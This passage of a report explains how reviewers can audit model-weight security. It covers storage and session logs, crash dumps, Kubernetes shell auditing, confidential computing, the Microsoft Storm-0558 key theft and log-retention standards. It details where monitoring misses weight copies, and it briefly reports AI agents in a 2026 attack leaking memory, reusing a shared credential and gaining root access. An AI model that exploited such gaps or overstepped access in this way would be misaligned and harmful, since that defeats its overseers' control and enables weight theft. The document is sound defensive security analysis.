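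| Saved checkpoints | Storage log, if it covers writes and reads in the new location |

To save time, one machine in a 1,000-machine job can read the model files from storage and pass them to the other 999. Starting the job then adds only 2,000 reads to the storage log instead of 2 million, so the reviewer has to know how the job loads the model before deciding how many reads are too many.

Accelerators on different machines can often write directly into each other's memory, so monitoring software that relies on the operating system may miss these transfers. This traffic is constant during training, and an extra 2 terabytes would be hard to notice. A theft is easier to detect by measuring what leaves the cluster, because a machine that serves customers mostly sends out text, and 2 terabytes is roughly 2 trillion characters.

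If a training job saves a checkpoint to a cloud account that the developer doesn't own, the developer's storage log may have no entry for it. To check for such copies, the reviewer needs network records or proof that the developer's settings blocked writes to outside accounts.

### Traces left by dumps, debuggers and management tools

Several ordinary engineering tools can copy or read a machine's memory. They typically leave the traces below, but these depend on the operating system and its settings.

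| Route | Usual trace | What the trace leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Crash dump of one program | Crash entry in the system log, and a file | Who later opened or copied the file |
| Crash dump of a whole machine | A restart, and a file on the machine or a dump server | Who later opened or copied the file |
| Accelerator memory dump | A file, and a job setting that allows such dumps | Who later opened or copied the file |
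| Debugger attached to a running program, which can pause it and read its memory | An entry if engineers set the system to log this, and perhaps a pause in the job's output | Which parts of memory the user read |
| Interactive session in a container | A request in the cluster's control log | The commands the user typed |
| Virtual-machine snapshot that includes memory | An entry in the virtualization system's log, and a file | What anyone did with the file |
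| Swap file, where the system moves memory contents when space runs short | Totals of data moved | Which data moved, and who read the file |
| Hibernation file, which stores memory while a machine is off | Entries when the machine stops and resumes | Who read the file in between |
| Hardware management controller, a small computer that controls the server from outside its operating system | The controller's own record of sign-ins and restarts | Most of what the user did |

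Crash dumps deserve particular attention because they create unintended copies. Engineers often send the dumps to a separate debugging system, where more people can open them. In 2023, Microsoft's first explanation for the theft of one of its signing keys was that the key had left a secure network in a crash dump.

A dump may not contain the whole model. Many systems limit the size of a dump, and a 30-gigabyte file could hold at most 1.5% of the 2-terabyte model. If the program has already moved the weights to the accelerators and freed its main memory, an ordinary dump may hold almost none of them. Whole-machine dumps are often set to leave out the memory of ordinary programs. The reviewer should ask for these settings and a list of dump files sorted by size.

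Reviewers can check the dump records against the job scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, because it records failed jobs separately. Suppose the scheduler shows 40 crashes on machines set to write dumps, while the dump folder and its deletion records account for only 37 files. The other three dumps may have failed to save because the disk was full, but the developer should be able to show that.

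Management controllers are easy to forget because a different team often runs them. Many can store only a limited number of log entries, so the reviewer should ask whether the developer copies those entries elsewhere. An unexplained restart in the operating-system log is a reason to check the controller's log for the same minute.

Memory can also leak through a software flaw, without a dump or a debugger. OpenAI says that during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, an agent created a data file that made a production machine return a limited segment of its memory. The only trace of such a leak may be an ordinary-looking request in the service's own log. Extracting a 2-terabyte model in small pieces would take many requests, so this method is more plausible for stealing a password or key.

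### A session record and a command record

Many companies run jobs in containers, which keep a program separate from others on the same machine. Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, groups them into pods. An engineer with the right permission can open a command line inside a running pod by sending a request to the Kubernetes control server.

Suppose an engineer called L. Brandt does this on gpu-412 at 14:20, while Okafor's job 7731 is running. If audit logging is on, the control server records Brandt's name, the time and the pod. But GoLinuxCloud's *Kubernetes Audit Logging with Policy Examples* explains that these entries describe requests to the server, not processes inside containers. The reviewer can see that Brandt opened a session but not whether Brandt checked a temperature reading or copied the model.

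The standard command for opening a session in a container "does not provide any kind of audit" of what happens inside, according to the description of *kubectl-rexec*, a plugin the payments company Adyen wrote to fill this gap. Adding more general logging may not be enough. Red Hat's *Auditing commands run inside Pods' containers on OCP* describes a customer who had connected both the control server's log and the machines to an audit system but still couldn't see what authorized users did inside containers.

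The record of sessions may be incomplete. Red Hat's *OpenShift Logging and Kubernetes Auditing* lists four commands to audit (rsh, exec, attach and debug), so a reviewer who searches for only one could miss sessions opened with another. According to the same article, a company can also set different logging rules for different groups, for example by recording the contents of requests from regular users but not from administrators. The reviewer therefore needs the complete rules, as with storage logs.

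Alerts based on the same log have the same limit. The detection rule in Elastic's *Kubernetes User Exec into Pod* checks every five minutes for attempts to open a session and rates them medium severity. Where engineers open sessions every day, someone has to decide which alerts matter, usually without knowing what commands the engineers ran.

### Why the storage log names the wrong person

Brandt's session runs inside Okafor's job and can use the job's permissions. Elastic warns that a shell (a command-line session) in a pod gives access to any data the pod is allowed to reach, including secrets such as passwords and keys.

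If Brandt uses that access to read the weights from storage again, the storage log will show the role model-loader, credential C-58 and machine gpu-412. The identity log links C-58 to Okafor, so the reviewer could wrongly conclude that Okafor read the model twice. If Brandt copies the files from the local disk instead, the storage log will contain only the original 2,000 reads by Okafor's job.

RAND's lowest security level calls for a log of which account accessed the weights and when. The example developer meets that standard in both cases, but the account belongs to a program. After an authorized read, the log can't show which of the people with access to the machine used the copy.

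Shared credentials make this worse. Before July 2026, many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same credential for Artifactory, the internal server that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads on July 5 and 6, after agents used it to help gain administrator access.

**Session recording** saves what passes through an interactive session. Tailscale, a networking company, offered a version that recorded the command, its output, and the pod and container involved. Such a recording would probably show Brandt starting a copy, but if Brandt ran a prepared script, it might contain only the script's name. Some products also omit whole kinds of traffic. Apono's *Kubernetes session audit data reference* says its product does not capture the contents of port-forwarding tunnels, which carry network traffic between a pod and a user's computer.

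The reviewer should compare the recordings with the control server's list of sessions. If the list has 600 sessions on machines that held weights during the 12 months, and the developer has recordings of only 540, the developer needs other evidence about what happened in the remaining 60, or 10%. Session length is poor evidence, because a user can leave a program running after closing the session. The machine's outgoing traffic in the hours after the session closes is more useful.

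The developer must also be able to play the recordings. Tailscale no longer offers this feature and plans to end support for existing users in August 2027, so a developer using it should make sure old recordings remain readable.

**Host sensors** are programs that record operating-system activity, such as which programs start and which files they open. They can record actions that a session recorder misses, including those of a script. In *Audit user activity*, a forum thread about Jupyter, a notebook program popular with researchers, one user found that command logging worked in an ordinary shell but recorded nothing from Jupyter's own terminal. Another replied that logs from Jupyter itself would be unsuitable for an audit anyway, because users could change the code to falsify or remove entries. He recommended recording at the operating-system level and denying users root access (full control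 of the machine).

That condition can fail during an attack. On July 19, 2026, agents inside OpenAI's systems gained root access on a worker machine. Someone with root access may be able to stop a sensor or alter entries still on the machine, so the sensor should send each entry off the machine immediately. The reviewer should also ask for every period when a sensor stopped reporting. OpenAI has since begun adding host sensors to detect when people or programs gain extra permissions or behave unusually, along with automated checks on whether its controls work.

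**Job and session identity** connects these records to a person. By default, Kubernetes doesn't pass the user's identity into a session, according to CNCF's *Auditing user activity in pods and nodes with the Security Profiles Operator* (2025). CNCF is the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, and the tool it describes restores the link in three steps:

1. Brandt's request to open a session gets a unique number, which the control server logs next to Brandt's name.
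2. The tool adds that number to the session's environment, a set of values that programs in the session can read.
3. When a program runs in the session, the tool records the number with the program's activity, so a reviewer can look it up in the control server's log.

A program that runs in the container but has no number needs an explanation, because it may belong to the job itself or come from a session that the tool failed to label.

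The developer can also give each job its own short-lived storage credential, and give interactive sessions a different one in the engineer's name. If Brandt's session can't use the job's credential, any new read of the weights from that session will appear in the storage log under Brandt's name. Copying from local disk or memory requires no storage credential, so the developer would still need host sensors or session recordings for those copies.

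### Removing a route instead of logging it

The developer can avoid some of this work by making a route unavailable, for example by disabling crash dumps and swap, removing debuggers from the machines, or preventing anyone from opening an interactive session. The reviewer then needs evidence that the restriction was in force on every relevant machine throughout the 12 months, and that nobody could lift it unnoticed.

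Checking which tools are installed on the machines is often easier than checking a year of activity. If all 1,000 machines start from the same software image, a file containing the operating system and its programs, the reviewer can examine that image and confirm that every machine used it. But if administrators can install a debugger while a machine is running, its absence from the image proves little. If they can start a machine from a different image, even for an hour, the reviewer also needs a record of every start.

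In confidential computing, the processor encrypts a protected program's memory, so an administrator of the underlying machine who copies it should get unreadable data. The processor can also calculate a cryptographic fingerprint of the software as it starts and sign a statement containing that fingerprint. A separate key service can check the statement and provide the key that decrypts the weights only if the software is on an approved list. The log of those checks would be valuable to a reviewer because it would show which software received the key each time.

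Encryption doesn't protect the weights from the program that is using them. If the approved software includes a debugger or allows a shell, someone inside the protected environment can still read the weights. RAND therefore recommended in 2024 that the protected environment meet three conditions. It must resist physical attacks. It must create the key that encrypts the weights and be the only place that stores it. It must run only approved, audited code that outputs only the model's answers. A key service outside the protected environment would not meet the second condition, and the reviewer would have to examine who could get keys from it.

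RAND said at the time that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet protect against physical attacks and might not be ready for production. Companies have since put it into large-scale use. According to NVIDIA, which sells the GPUs, Apple's Private Cloud Compute now uses NVIDIA GPUs with confidential computing on Google Cloud. NVIDIA's account doesn't establish that the GPUs meet RAND's condition on physical attacks.

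### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs AI models for requests that are too demanding for the user's Apple device. Apple designed it to keep users' data private, even from Apple's own staff. Apple does not promise that the system prevents theft of model weights, but it shows how a company can run a large model without several of the routes above.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the machines have no remote shell, interactive debugging or debugging tools. Each machine's hardware allows only code that Apple has signed and approved for that machine, and nobody can add more while it is running. The machines also have no general-purpose logging, and only log entries and measurements that Apple has specified and audited in advance can leave them. A reviewer would therefore have fewer logs to read and would depend more on checking the software.

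Apple makes that possible for outsiders. It records a fingerprint of all the code in a public log from which nobody can remove an entry undetected, and publishes the software within 90 days. A user's device sends data only to machines that can prove they run software listed in the log. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers check the log, download each release and run it on a Mac.

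A developer could adapt this to its weights by having the key service refuse keys to any machine whose software isn't on the list. A developer that didn't want to publish the software could show it to a reviewer in confidence. The reviewer would have to inspect what each release allows to leave the machine, because genuine software can still contain a function that exports the weights.

In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced the move to Google Cloud. Apple says it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone to stop attacks by people with privileged access outside the protected environment. It also requires that outsiders be able to check the underlying software, down to the firmware that controls the hardware, and it keeps a tamper-evident record of all the Google hardware in the system. The full protections were due to arrive gradually over the summer preview,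 so a reviewer of such a system would have to establish when each one took effect and limit any finding accordingly.

Apple also hired a conventional auditor, Ernst & Young, to examine management's statement about controls over the system that prepares Private Cloud Compute machines for use (Apple, 2026). The examination covered May 2025 through April 2026. It is closer to what a weights reviewer needs to judge a 12-month claim than an inspection of published software, which doesn't show whether staff followed procedures all year. But it covered only that system, and a weights reviewer would need similar work on every system that handles weights or their keys.

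### What engineers lose

Apple's approach fits machines that run approved software and answer requests. It is harder to apply to training because researchers change the code often and jobs may fail in new ways. If one machine in 1,000 stops responding, the other 999 may have to wait. An engineer would normally open a session on the stuck machine, attach a debugger and see what the program was doing. Without those tools, the engineer may have to add log messages, restart the job and wait for the failure to happen again.

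The restrictions can be expensive. Suppose the example developer trains on 1,000 machines with eight accelerators each, at an illustrative $2 per accelerator-hour. An idle hour costs $16,000. If the restrictions add three hours of downtime to one failure a week, they cost about $2.5 million a year, not counting engineers' time or the delay to the model.

RAND acknowledges that popular tools for debugging and interpretability research (the study of how a model works internally) give full access to the weights, so they don't meet its third security level's requirement for software that makes copying harder. Its suggested alternatives include limiting engineers to a few reviewed functions that are hard to misuse. Even a function that returns one weight at a time would be ruled out, because a user could call it repeatedly. Engineers could also work freely in a room with no outside connections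 or storage devices.

Another option is to let researchers run any code but limit how much data can leave. RAND gives an example limit of less than 1% of the size of the weights per year, and recommends calculating that size as if each weight took 4 bits. For the example developer, 1% of half a terabyte is 5 gigabytes a year. At that rate, copying the whole 4-bit model would take 100 years, but a single 30-gigabyte crash dump would use up six years' allowance, so engineers would have to examine dumps inside the restricted environment. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought output limits were very useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to it.

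A developer might reasonably remove shells and disable memory dumps on the machines that serve customers, but keep debugging tools on the training cluster, with recorded sessions and a limit on outgoing data. Engineers could reproduce some failures with a small model whose weights are not worth stealing. For many failures they need only a stack trace, which lists the functions a program was running when it stopped and can leave out the contents of memory.

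Some developers will want to keep an emergency shell for outages. Apple decided against one because limits on such access are very hard to enforce during a session, and an administrator trying to save data from a failing machine could accidentally copy sensitive data. If the example developer keeps one, the developer could require two people to approve each use and remove the weights from the machine before opening the session. If a failure occurs only with the weights loaded, they have to stay on the machine, and the reviewer should expect a recording of the session and an account of every file that left the machine.

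## Microsoft's stolen signing key and the missing logs

In 2023, hackers used a signing key stolen from Microsoft to read the email of senior American officials. Microsoft published an explanation of the theft, then had to correct it because the company lacked the evidence to support it. A government board investigated, so outsiders can see which records Microsoft had and which it didn't.

### What the key could do

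When someone signs in to an online service such as email, the sign-in system issues a token, a small piece of data that proves who the user is. It signs the token with a private key, and the email service checks the signature with a matching public key. As Microsoft (2023) explained in its analysis of the attack, anyone who obtains the private key can forge tokens that the email service will accept. The thief doesn't need the user's password.

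Microsoft created this key in 2016 for consumer accounts. It planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a panel of US officials and industry experts set up under the Department of Homeland Security. Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped replacing them after a major outage linked to that process. It had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active.

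A consumer key should not have opened government departments' mailboxes. But according to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the company switched its mail systems in 2022 to a combined list of consumer and enterprise keys. The mail developers wrongly assumed that a shared software library checked which accounts each key was for, so the 2016 key gave access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organizations.

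### How the State Department found the intrusion

Microsoft named the hacking group Storm-0558, and the Cyber Safety Review Board describes it as affiliated with the Chinese government. Starting in May 2023, the group used forged tokens to enter mailboxes at 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

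The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. On June 15 its security team noticed unusual access to the department's mail systems, and the next day the team received several alerts from a rule it had written and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule searched a log called MailItemsAccessed for applications reading mailboxes in unusual ways. It had produced false alarms before, but the team investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft. Only customers with a premium license could see that log, and few, if any, of the other victims had that license.

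Microsoft's investigators at first assumed that the group was stealing genuine tokens from infected devices. They then compared the credentials used in the mail system with Microsoft's records of the tokens it had issued, and the two didn't match. By June 26 they knew that someone was forging tokens with the 2016 key. No Microsoft system signed tokens that way, so Microsoft could find the group's other requests by searching for this misuse of the key.

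The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later imitated the group's method in a test and concluded that the group could not have avoided leaving entries in MailItemsAccessed. The log therefore recorded this kind of access reliably, but Microsoft had not collected it for customers without the license. When Microsoft turned it on for other victims, they could see only new activity. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that June 21 was the date the group had accessed the department's data, but logs later showed access on June 6.

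The start of the intrusion is uncertain. Microsoft published a start date of May 15, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that the group may have started earlier, because Microsoft apparently based the date on logs that it normally kept for 30 days.

### The explanation of September 2023

Microsoft still had to find out how the group got the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole the key during its creation and that a quantum computer broke the encryption. For each one, a team tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen, and that Microsoft would detect it if it did.

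On September 6, 2023, Microsoft announced that its technical investigation had concluded, and gave this sequence of events:

1. In April 2021, the consumer signing system crashed and produced a crash dump. Software should have removed the key from the dump, but a timing fault let it remain, and Microsoft's systems didn't detect it.
2. Staff believed the dump was safe and moved it from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, which was connected to the internet. Another scan missed the key there.
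3. Storm-0558 later compromised the corporate account of an engineer who had access to the debugging environment.
4. The group used that account to take the dump.

For the last step, Microsoft said that because of its log retention policies, "we don't have logs with specific evidence of this exfiltration by this ...". It called this route "the most probable mechanism".

Many security specialists praised the account. The Stack quoted Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency employee, as saying it had "reset the bar" for transparency about incidents. The Stack itself called the explanation a best guess and pointed out that Microsoft gave no dates for the dump's move or the compromise of the engineer's account. But TechTarget's *How Storm-0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft* reported that the company had "confirmed" the theft from its own network. That reading is understandable,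 because Microsoft introduced the earlier steps with phrases such as "our investigation found" and expressed doubt only about the last step.

### The correction and the Board's findings

Soon after publishing this account, Microsoft realized that it had never found a dump with the key in it. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board so in November 2023, but did not correct the public account until March 12, 2024. The correction changed most of the steps:

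| Part of the account | September 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The key in the dump | The April 2021 dump contained the key | Microsoft has not found a dump containing the key |
| The timing fault | It let the key into the dump | It affected only whether the dump could leave the secure environment |
| The move to the debugging environment | It happened, in line with standard practice | Microsoft did not prohibit such moves at the time, so it could have happened |
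| Scanning for keys | Scans missed the key, and Microsoft has fixed the problem | Microsoft is still finding limitations in its scanning technology |
| The theft | The group most probably took the key from the dump | The leading hypothesis is that the key left the secure environment through operational errors and the group reached it in the debugging environment |

The new version of the hypothesis doesn't mention a crash dump. That may be how Microsoft could keep it as the leading explanation even though, according to the Board, the company considered the crash-dump theory no more likely than the others.

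Some evidence supported the part about the engineer. The Board reports that Storm-0558 got into Microsoft's corporate network through an engineer's account between April and August 2021 and looked for documents about identity systems. The engineer had come from Affirmed Networks, a company Microsoft bought in 2020, and Microsoft believes the group had compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. But Microsoft had no direct evidence that this intrusion led to the theft of the key. It connected the two because it knew of no other intrusion into its network by the same group. This is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but the group could have stolen the key in an intrusion that Microsoft never noticed.

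The Board published its report on April 2, 2024. It concluded that Microsoft didn't know how or when the group obtained the key, and had no logs or other evidence that the key had been in a crash dump. It also criticized Microsoft's delay in correcting its public account. Microsoft had told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because a company that doesn't know how a key was stolen can't know whether it has fixed the weakness. Customers who thought Microsoft had found the cause also couldn't judge their own risk. The Board recommended that cloud companies tell customers what the companies have and haven't established, and promptly correct significant mistakes.

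At a hearing in June 2024, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility for every finding, though he thought it was probably a mistake for a company's competitors to sit on the Board. Representative Bennie Thompson said it was still not known how the group got the key, according to the transcript in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *A Cascade of Security Failures* (2024).

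Microsoft also didn't add the correction to all of its own pages. In August 2024 it updated its July 2023 technical analysis with a new name for the group, but left a note that the investigation into the theft was complete. The page where Microsoft (2023) first disclosed the attack has a similar note that the investigation "has concluded". A reviewer who relies on a developer's public account of an incident should therefore ask whether the developer has since corrected it.

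### Four failures in the evidence

Microsoft's policy was that keys should not leave the production environment, so a list of the key's copies based on that policy would have missed any copy in the debugging environment. After looking again at the 2021 intrusion, Microsoft began searching its whole network for the key, and it was still searching when the Board finished its review. Nobody has shown that a debugging copy existed, though Microsoft could not rule one out. A weights reviewer should likewise not accept a rule against copying files as evidence that there are no extra copies.

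Microsoft originally said that staff moved the dump because they believed it contained no key. A clean scan wouldn't prove that, because a scan can find only what its designers taught it to recognize. Microsoft's later search found no dump containing the key, but the scanner may have missed the key, or someone may have deleted the dump in the two years before the search began.

A scanner that looks for the names or cryptographic fingerprints of model files would probably miss weights in a memory dump, because the program that loaded them has arranged them differently than in the files. The reviewer could ask the developer to load a small test model, dump the machine's memory, and see whether the scanner finds the weights.

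**Expired logs.** The 2021 intrusion took place roughly 22 to 26 months before the State Department raised the alarm, and by then Microsoft no longer had the logs it needed. Its statement about retention doesn't make clear whether its systems had ever recorded who opened dump files. If they hadn't, keeping the logs longer would not have helped. The Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to such keys and keep the logs well beyond the life of the key, which covers both possibilities.

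Microsoft has since agreed to give enterprise customers six months of logs at no extra cost. Smith told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the company had focused on the cost of keeping logs and should have acted sooner. The logs record activity in customers' accounts, so they would help a customer notice a forged token but would not show how someone took a key from Microsoft.

Microsoft published a hypothesis as a finding. It could have avoided this by listing the evidence for each step of its explanation before publication. For the claim that the dump contained the key, the list would have had to include which file it was and who had found the key in it, and nobody could have provided that. A weights reviewer can ask for the same list whenever a developer explains an incident, and can treat any step without a record as a guess.

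### Why Microsoft could not settle the question

If Microsoft had kept a complete log of the debugging environment, it could have checked whether the engineer's account opened the dump. An entry at the right time would have nearly confirmed the theory. If the log had covered every way of copying the dump and contained no such entry, Microsoft could have largely ruled the theory out.

Without the log, Microsoft could not tell whether the group took the key from a crash dump, got it from an insider, or stole it in some way outside its 46 hypotheses. Microsoft fixed several faults along a route that the thief may never have used. The Cyber Safety Review Board also considered it unresolved whether the group had taken other keys or sensitive data.

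Microsoft could limit the damage without knowing how the key was stolen. It revoked all the consumer signing keys that had been valid at the time and issued new ones from better-protected systems. A developer can't revoke stolen weights, so it would depend even more on finding out how the thief got in if it wanted to protect its next model.

### Where the comparison with weights fails

A signing key of a common type takes up about 2 kilobytes. The example developer's model, at 2 terabytes, is about a billion times larger. A single small dump can contain a whole key, but if the developer limits dumps to 30 gigabytes, a thief would need at least 67 of them, each with a different part of the model. A fragment won't run as a model, though it may reveal something about the design. The model's size no longer protects it if a snapshot includes the memory of all eight accelerators on a machine such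 as gpu-412, because together they hold the entire model.

Totals of outgoing data might reveal the theft of a model, but they would have been little use to Microsoft's investigators, because nobody would notice an extra 2 kilobytes. Hourly totals for a network link come to only 8,760 figures a year, so a developer could store them for a decade, long after deleting the detailed logs. A thief could still copy a model over a year, at about 5.5 gigabytes a day, and that might go unnoticed on a busy link.

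Stolen weights are much harder to detect than a stolen key because running them requires no contact with the developer. Storm-0558 had to send its forged tokens to Microsoft's servers, and those requests left the log entries that the State Department found. Suppose a reviewer had asked Microsoft on May 14, 2023, the day before the published start of the attack, whether anyone had stolen the key. Microsoft could have honestly answered that it had no sign of a theft, although the group probably had the key by then. The group's own activity exposed the theft about a month later. If weights were stolen, the developer could honestly keep giving that answer for years.

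## How long logs are kept: federal and payment-card rules as benchmarks

Microsoft no longer had the logs it needed by the time it investigated the theft of its key. A reviewer who asks the example developer how long it keeps its logs needs something to compare the answer with. The Illinois law and the articles of the EU's AI Act described earlier don't mention weight-access logs, so they set no retention period (the time a company keeps entries before deleting them). Two other sets of rules do set periods for logs of sensitive systems, one written by the US government for its own agencies and the other by the payment-card industry for companies that handle card data.

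### The federal rule of 2021 and its replacement

In August 2021, after hackers breached SolarWinds, whose network software many agencies used, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies what to log and how long to keep the logs. OMB's *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (2021), usually called M-21-31, gives each kind of log a criticality level from 0 to 3, with 0 for the logs most useful in detecting attacks. An agency's rating, from EL0 to EL3, depends on how many of those levels its logging covers.

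The agency had to keep nearly every kind of log for 12 months in active storage, where staff can use it easily, and for 18 months in cold storage, which is cheaper and slower. That makes 30 months if the second period follows the first. It had to keep Google Cloud logs in active storage for only six months, for a total of 24. It had to keep full recordings of network traffic, which take up far more space, for only 72 hours.

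Several of the most critical logs are ones that a weights reviewer would want, including logs of access to stored files, changes to encryption keys and changes to the logging settings. The Google Cloud list includes "Data Read". The Amazon list includes CloudTrail with no requirement that it cover reads. It also includes S3 access logs, which record reads even if CloudTrail is on its default settings, though they may miss a few. Logs of who managed or accessed containers are at criticality 3, so a record of L. Brandt's session on gpu-412 would have been among the last that an agency had to collect.

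OMB rescinded M-21-31 on May 22, 2026, complaining that it had required agencies to keep "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility". OMB's replacement, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (M-26-14, 2026), requires logs to be searchable for six months and retrievable for 12, which reduces the required total from 30 months to 12. Analysts can use searchable data immediately, but retrievable data first needs some preparation, such as moving it out of an archive.

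The new memo also has a scale of five levels, whose retention figures don't quite match the memo's own minimum. The memo requires everyone to keep six months of logs searchable, but Level 3, called "Advanced", requires only three months of searchable logs and 12 months of retrievable ones. Only Level 4 includes the six searchable months. A developer that says it meets the federal government's advanced level might therefore have nine of its 12 months of logs in an archive.

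Agencies have until July 2027 to reach Level 3, 320 days after the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its technical guidance on August 20, 2026, according to Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*. CISA also encourages operators of critical infrastructure to use the guidance as a benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*. But M-26-14 covers only systems that agencies run or that others run for them, so an AI developer would be adopting it voluntarily for most of its own systems.

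### How many agencies complied

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked 23 civilian agencies against M-21-31 at the final deadline. GAO's *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023) gives these results:

| Rating | Logs the agency had to have | Deadline | Agencies at this rating in August 2023 |
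|---|---|---|---|
| EL0 | Some of the most critical logs are missing | None | 17 |
| EL1 | All of the most critical logs | August 2022 | 3 |
| EL2 | Criticality levels 0 to 2 | February 2023 | 0 |
| EL3 | All levels | August 2023 | 3 |

Only the Department of Agriculture, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration met the requirement. Officials at Agriculture and the Small Business Administration credited work their agencies had begun before the memo.

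GAO recommended that 19 of the other agencies fully meet the federal logging requirements. As of May 2026, all 19 recommendations were still open because the agencies hadn't supplied enough evidence to close them, according to the status list in GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023). The list doesn't update the agencies' ratings, and some may have improved without proving it. GAO will now check the agencies against M-26-14 instead.

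The figure of 17 probably makes federal logging look worse than it was. An agency could claim a rating only if all its systems met it, and one official told GAO that his agency had completed 98% of the requirements for EL1 but was still at EL0. M-26-14 has agencies report the percentage of their systems at each level, which is fairer to an agency with thousands of systems. But the old method is better for weights. If the example developer logs reads of 23 of its 24 stored copies, it has covered 96% of them, but a thief who knows about the gap can still take the model from the unlogged copy.

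Seventeen agencies cited funding or other resource limits as an obstacle, and 17 said they needed more storage. One agency was collecting 7 terabytes of logs a day and keeping them for a year. An official there estimated that compliance would require 70 terabytes a day. At that rate, 30 months of logs would take up about 64,000 terabytes, about 25 times what the agency was keeping. Another agency thought it would need more than nine years to comply unless it got money for extra contractors.

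A developer can't use this excuse for its storage log, which is much smaller. If each entry takes up 1.5 kilobytes, the example developer's 104 million reads a year produce 156 gigabytes of logs, or about 390 gigabytes over 30 months. Storing all 390 gigabytes costs about $9 a month at the earlier illustrative price of $23 per terabyte per month. If programs read each file in 100 pieces, the log grows to 39 terabytes and the bill to about $900 a month, which is still trivial for a company with a thousand machines full of accelerators.

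Records from host sensors cost more to store. If each of the 1,000 machines produces a gigabyte of operating-system records a day, 30 months of records would fill over 900 terabytes and cost about $21,000 a month to store. The developer might reasonably delete most of them sooner and keep only those involving interactive sessions, memory access or files containing weights.

### The payment-card standard

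Companies that handle card data follow PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), known as PCI DSS. Version 4.0.1 came out in June 2024, and the PCI Security Standards Council retired version 4.0 at the end of that year. Requirement 10 covers logging, and its main parts, as set out in WithPCI's *Requirement 10*, are easy to translate into questions about weights:

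- **Events.** The company logs each user's access to card data, everything that administrators do, and all access to the logs themselves, according to the list of requirements published by the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice.
- **Protection.** The company protects logs from destruction and unauthorized changes.
- **Review.** Logs of key systems need daily review, according to RSI Security's *PCI DSS Requirement 10*. The company sets the frequency for other systems through its own risk analysis, and has to deal with any anomalies that a review turns up.
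- **Retention.** The company keeps logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months "immediately available for analysis", in the wording reproduced by Microsoft.
- **Clocks.** The company keeps the time consistent across all its systems.
- **Failures.** The company promptly detects, reports and responds to failures of critical security controls.

A small clock error can make approved reads of the weights look unapproved. In the example, job 7731 started at 09:15:40 and read its first file at 09:15:58. If the storage system's clock runs 20 seconds slow, the read appears to come before the job, and a reviewer checking whether reads belong to approved jobs would wrongly flag it. With 2 million reads in each round of loading, such an error could produce enough false alarms to hide a real one. M-21-31 required timestamps in milliseconds, and agencies were to set their clocks from a GPS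 master clock if they could.

The card standard also includes a test for each requirement. For access to card data, the assessor has to examine both the logging settings and the log itself, according to WithPCI's *10.2.1.1 Audit logs capture all individual user access to cardholder data*. That is a good model for a weights review, because a reviewer who checked only the settings could miss that the system is producing no entries, and one who saw only a few real entries could miss that the system excludes most reads.

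### What developers have committed to

The last column of the table shows developers' public commitments on the same points as these rules. The commitments come from OpenAI's account of its changes after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and from the measures that companies accept when they sign the EU Code of Practice.

| | M-21-31 (2021 to May 2026) | M-26-14 (from May 2026) | PCI DSS 4.0.1 | OpenAI and signatories of the EU Code |
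|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to record | Access to stored files, sign-ins, administrators' actions | Which items someone accessed, changed or destroyed, and under what identity | Users' access to card data, administrators' actions, access to logs | OpenAI: extra permissions and unusual behavior on its machines. Code: every place where weights are stored |
| Total retention | 30 months for most logs | 12 months | 12 months | These measures don't determine a period |
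| Ready for immediate use | 12 months for most logs | 6 months (3 at Level 3) | 3 months | These measures don't determine a period |
| Monitoring | Software that looks for unusual behavior by users and programs | Automated alerts and real-time monitoring | Daily review for key systems | Code: alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device |
| Failures in logging | Alerts in near real time when logging stops | Not among the minimum requirements | Prompt detection and response | OpenAI: automated checks on whether its controls work |

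The developers' measures would help a reviewer find copies and notice suspicious activity. But a company with a perfect registry and sensors on every machine could still delete each read entry after 30 days without breaking any of the commitments in the table.

Public frameworks may not give a retention period, since a developer could probably comply with the Illinois law without publishing one. If a framework gives none, the reviewer should note that the developer has not publicly promised one and ask for the actual deletion setting on each log. That setting may be generous, but the developer can later change it without breaking a promise.

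### How long a weights claim needs

Storm-0558 may first have entered Microsoft's network in April 2021, about 26 months before the State Department noticed the stolen key in use in June 2023. If Microsoft had logged access to its debugging environment and kept the entries for 12 months, those from April 2021 would have expired in April 2022, 14 months before the discovery. A 30-month rule would have kept them until October 2023.

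Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board in November 2023 that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. That gave Microsoft a new reason to look at the April 2021 log entries, but under a 30-month rule they would have expired the month before. Companies therefore need a way to suspend deletion as soon as they suspect a theft. The reviewer should ask who at the developer can order this and how quickly it takes effect on every log.

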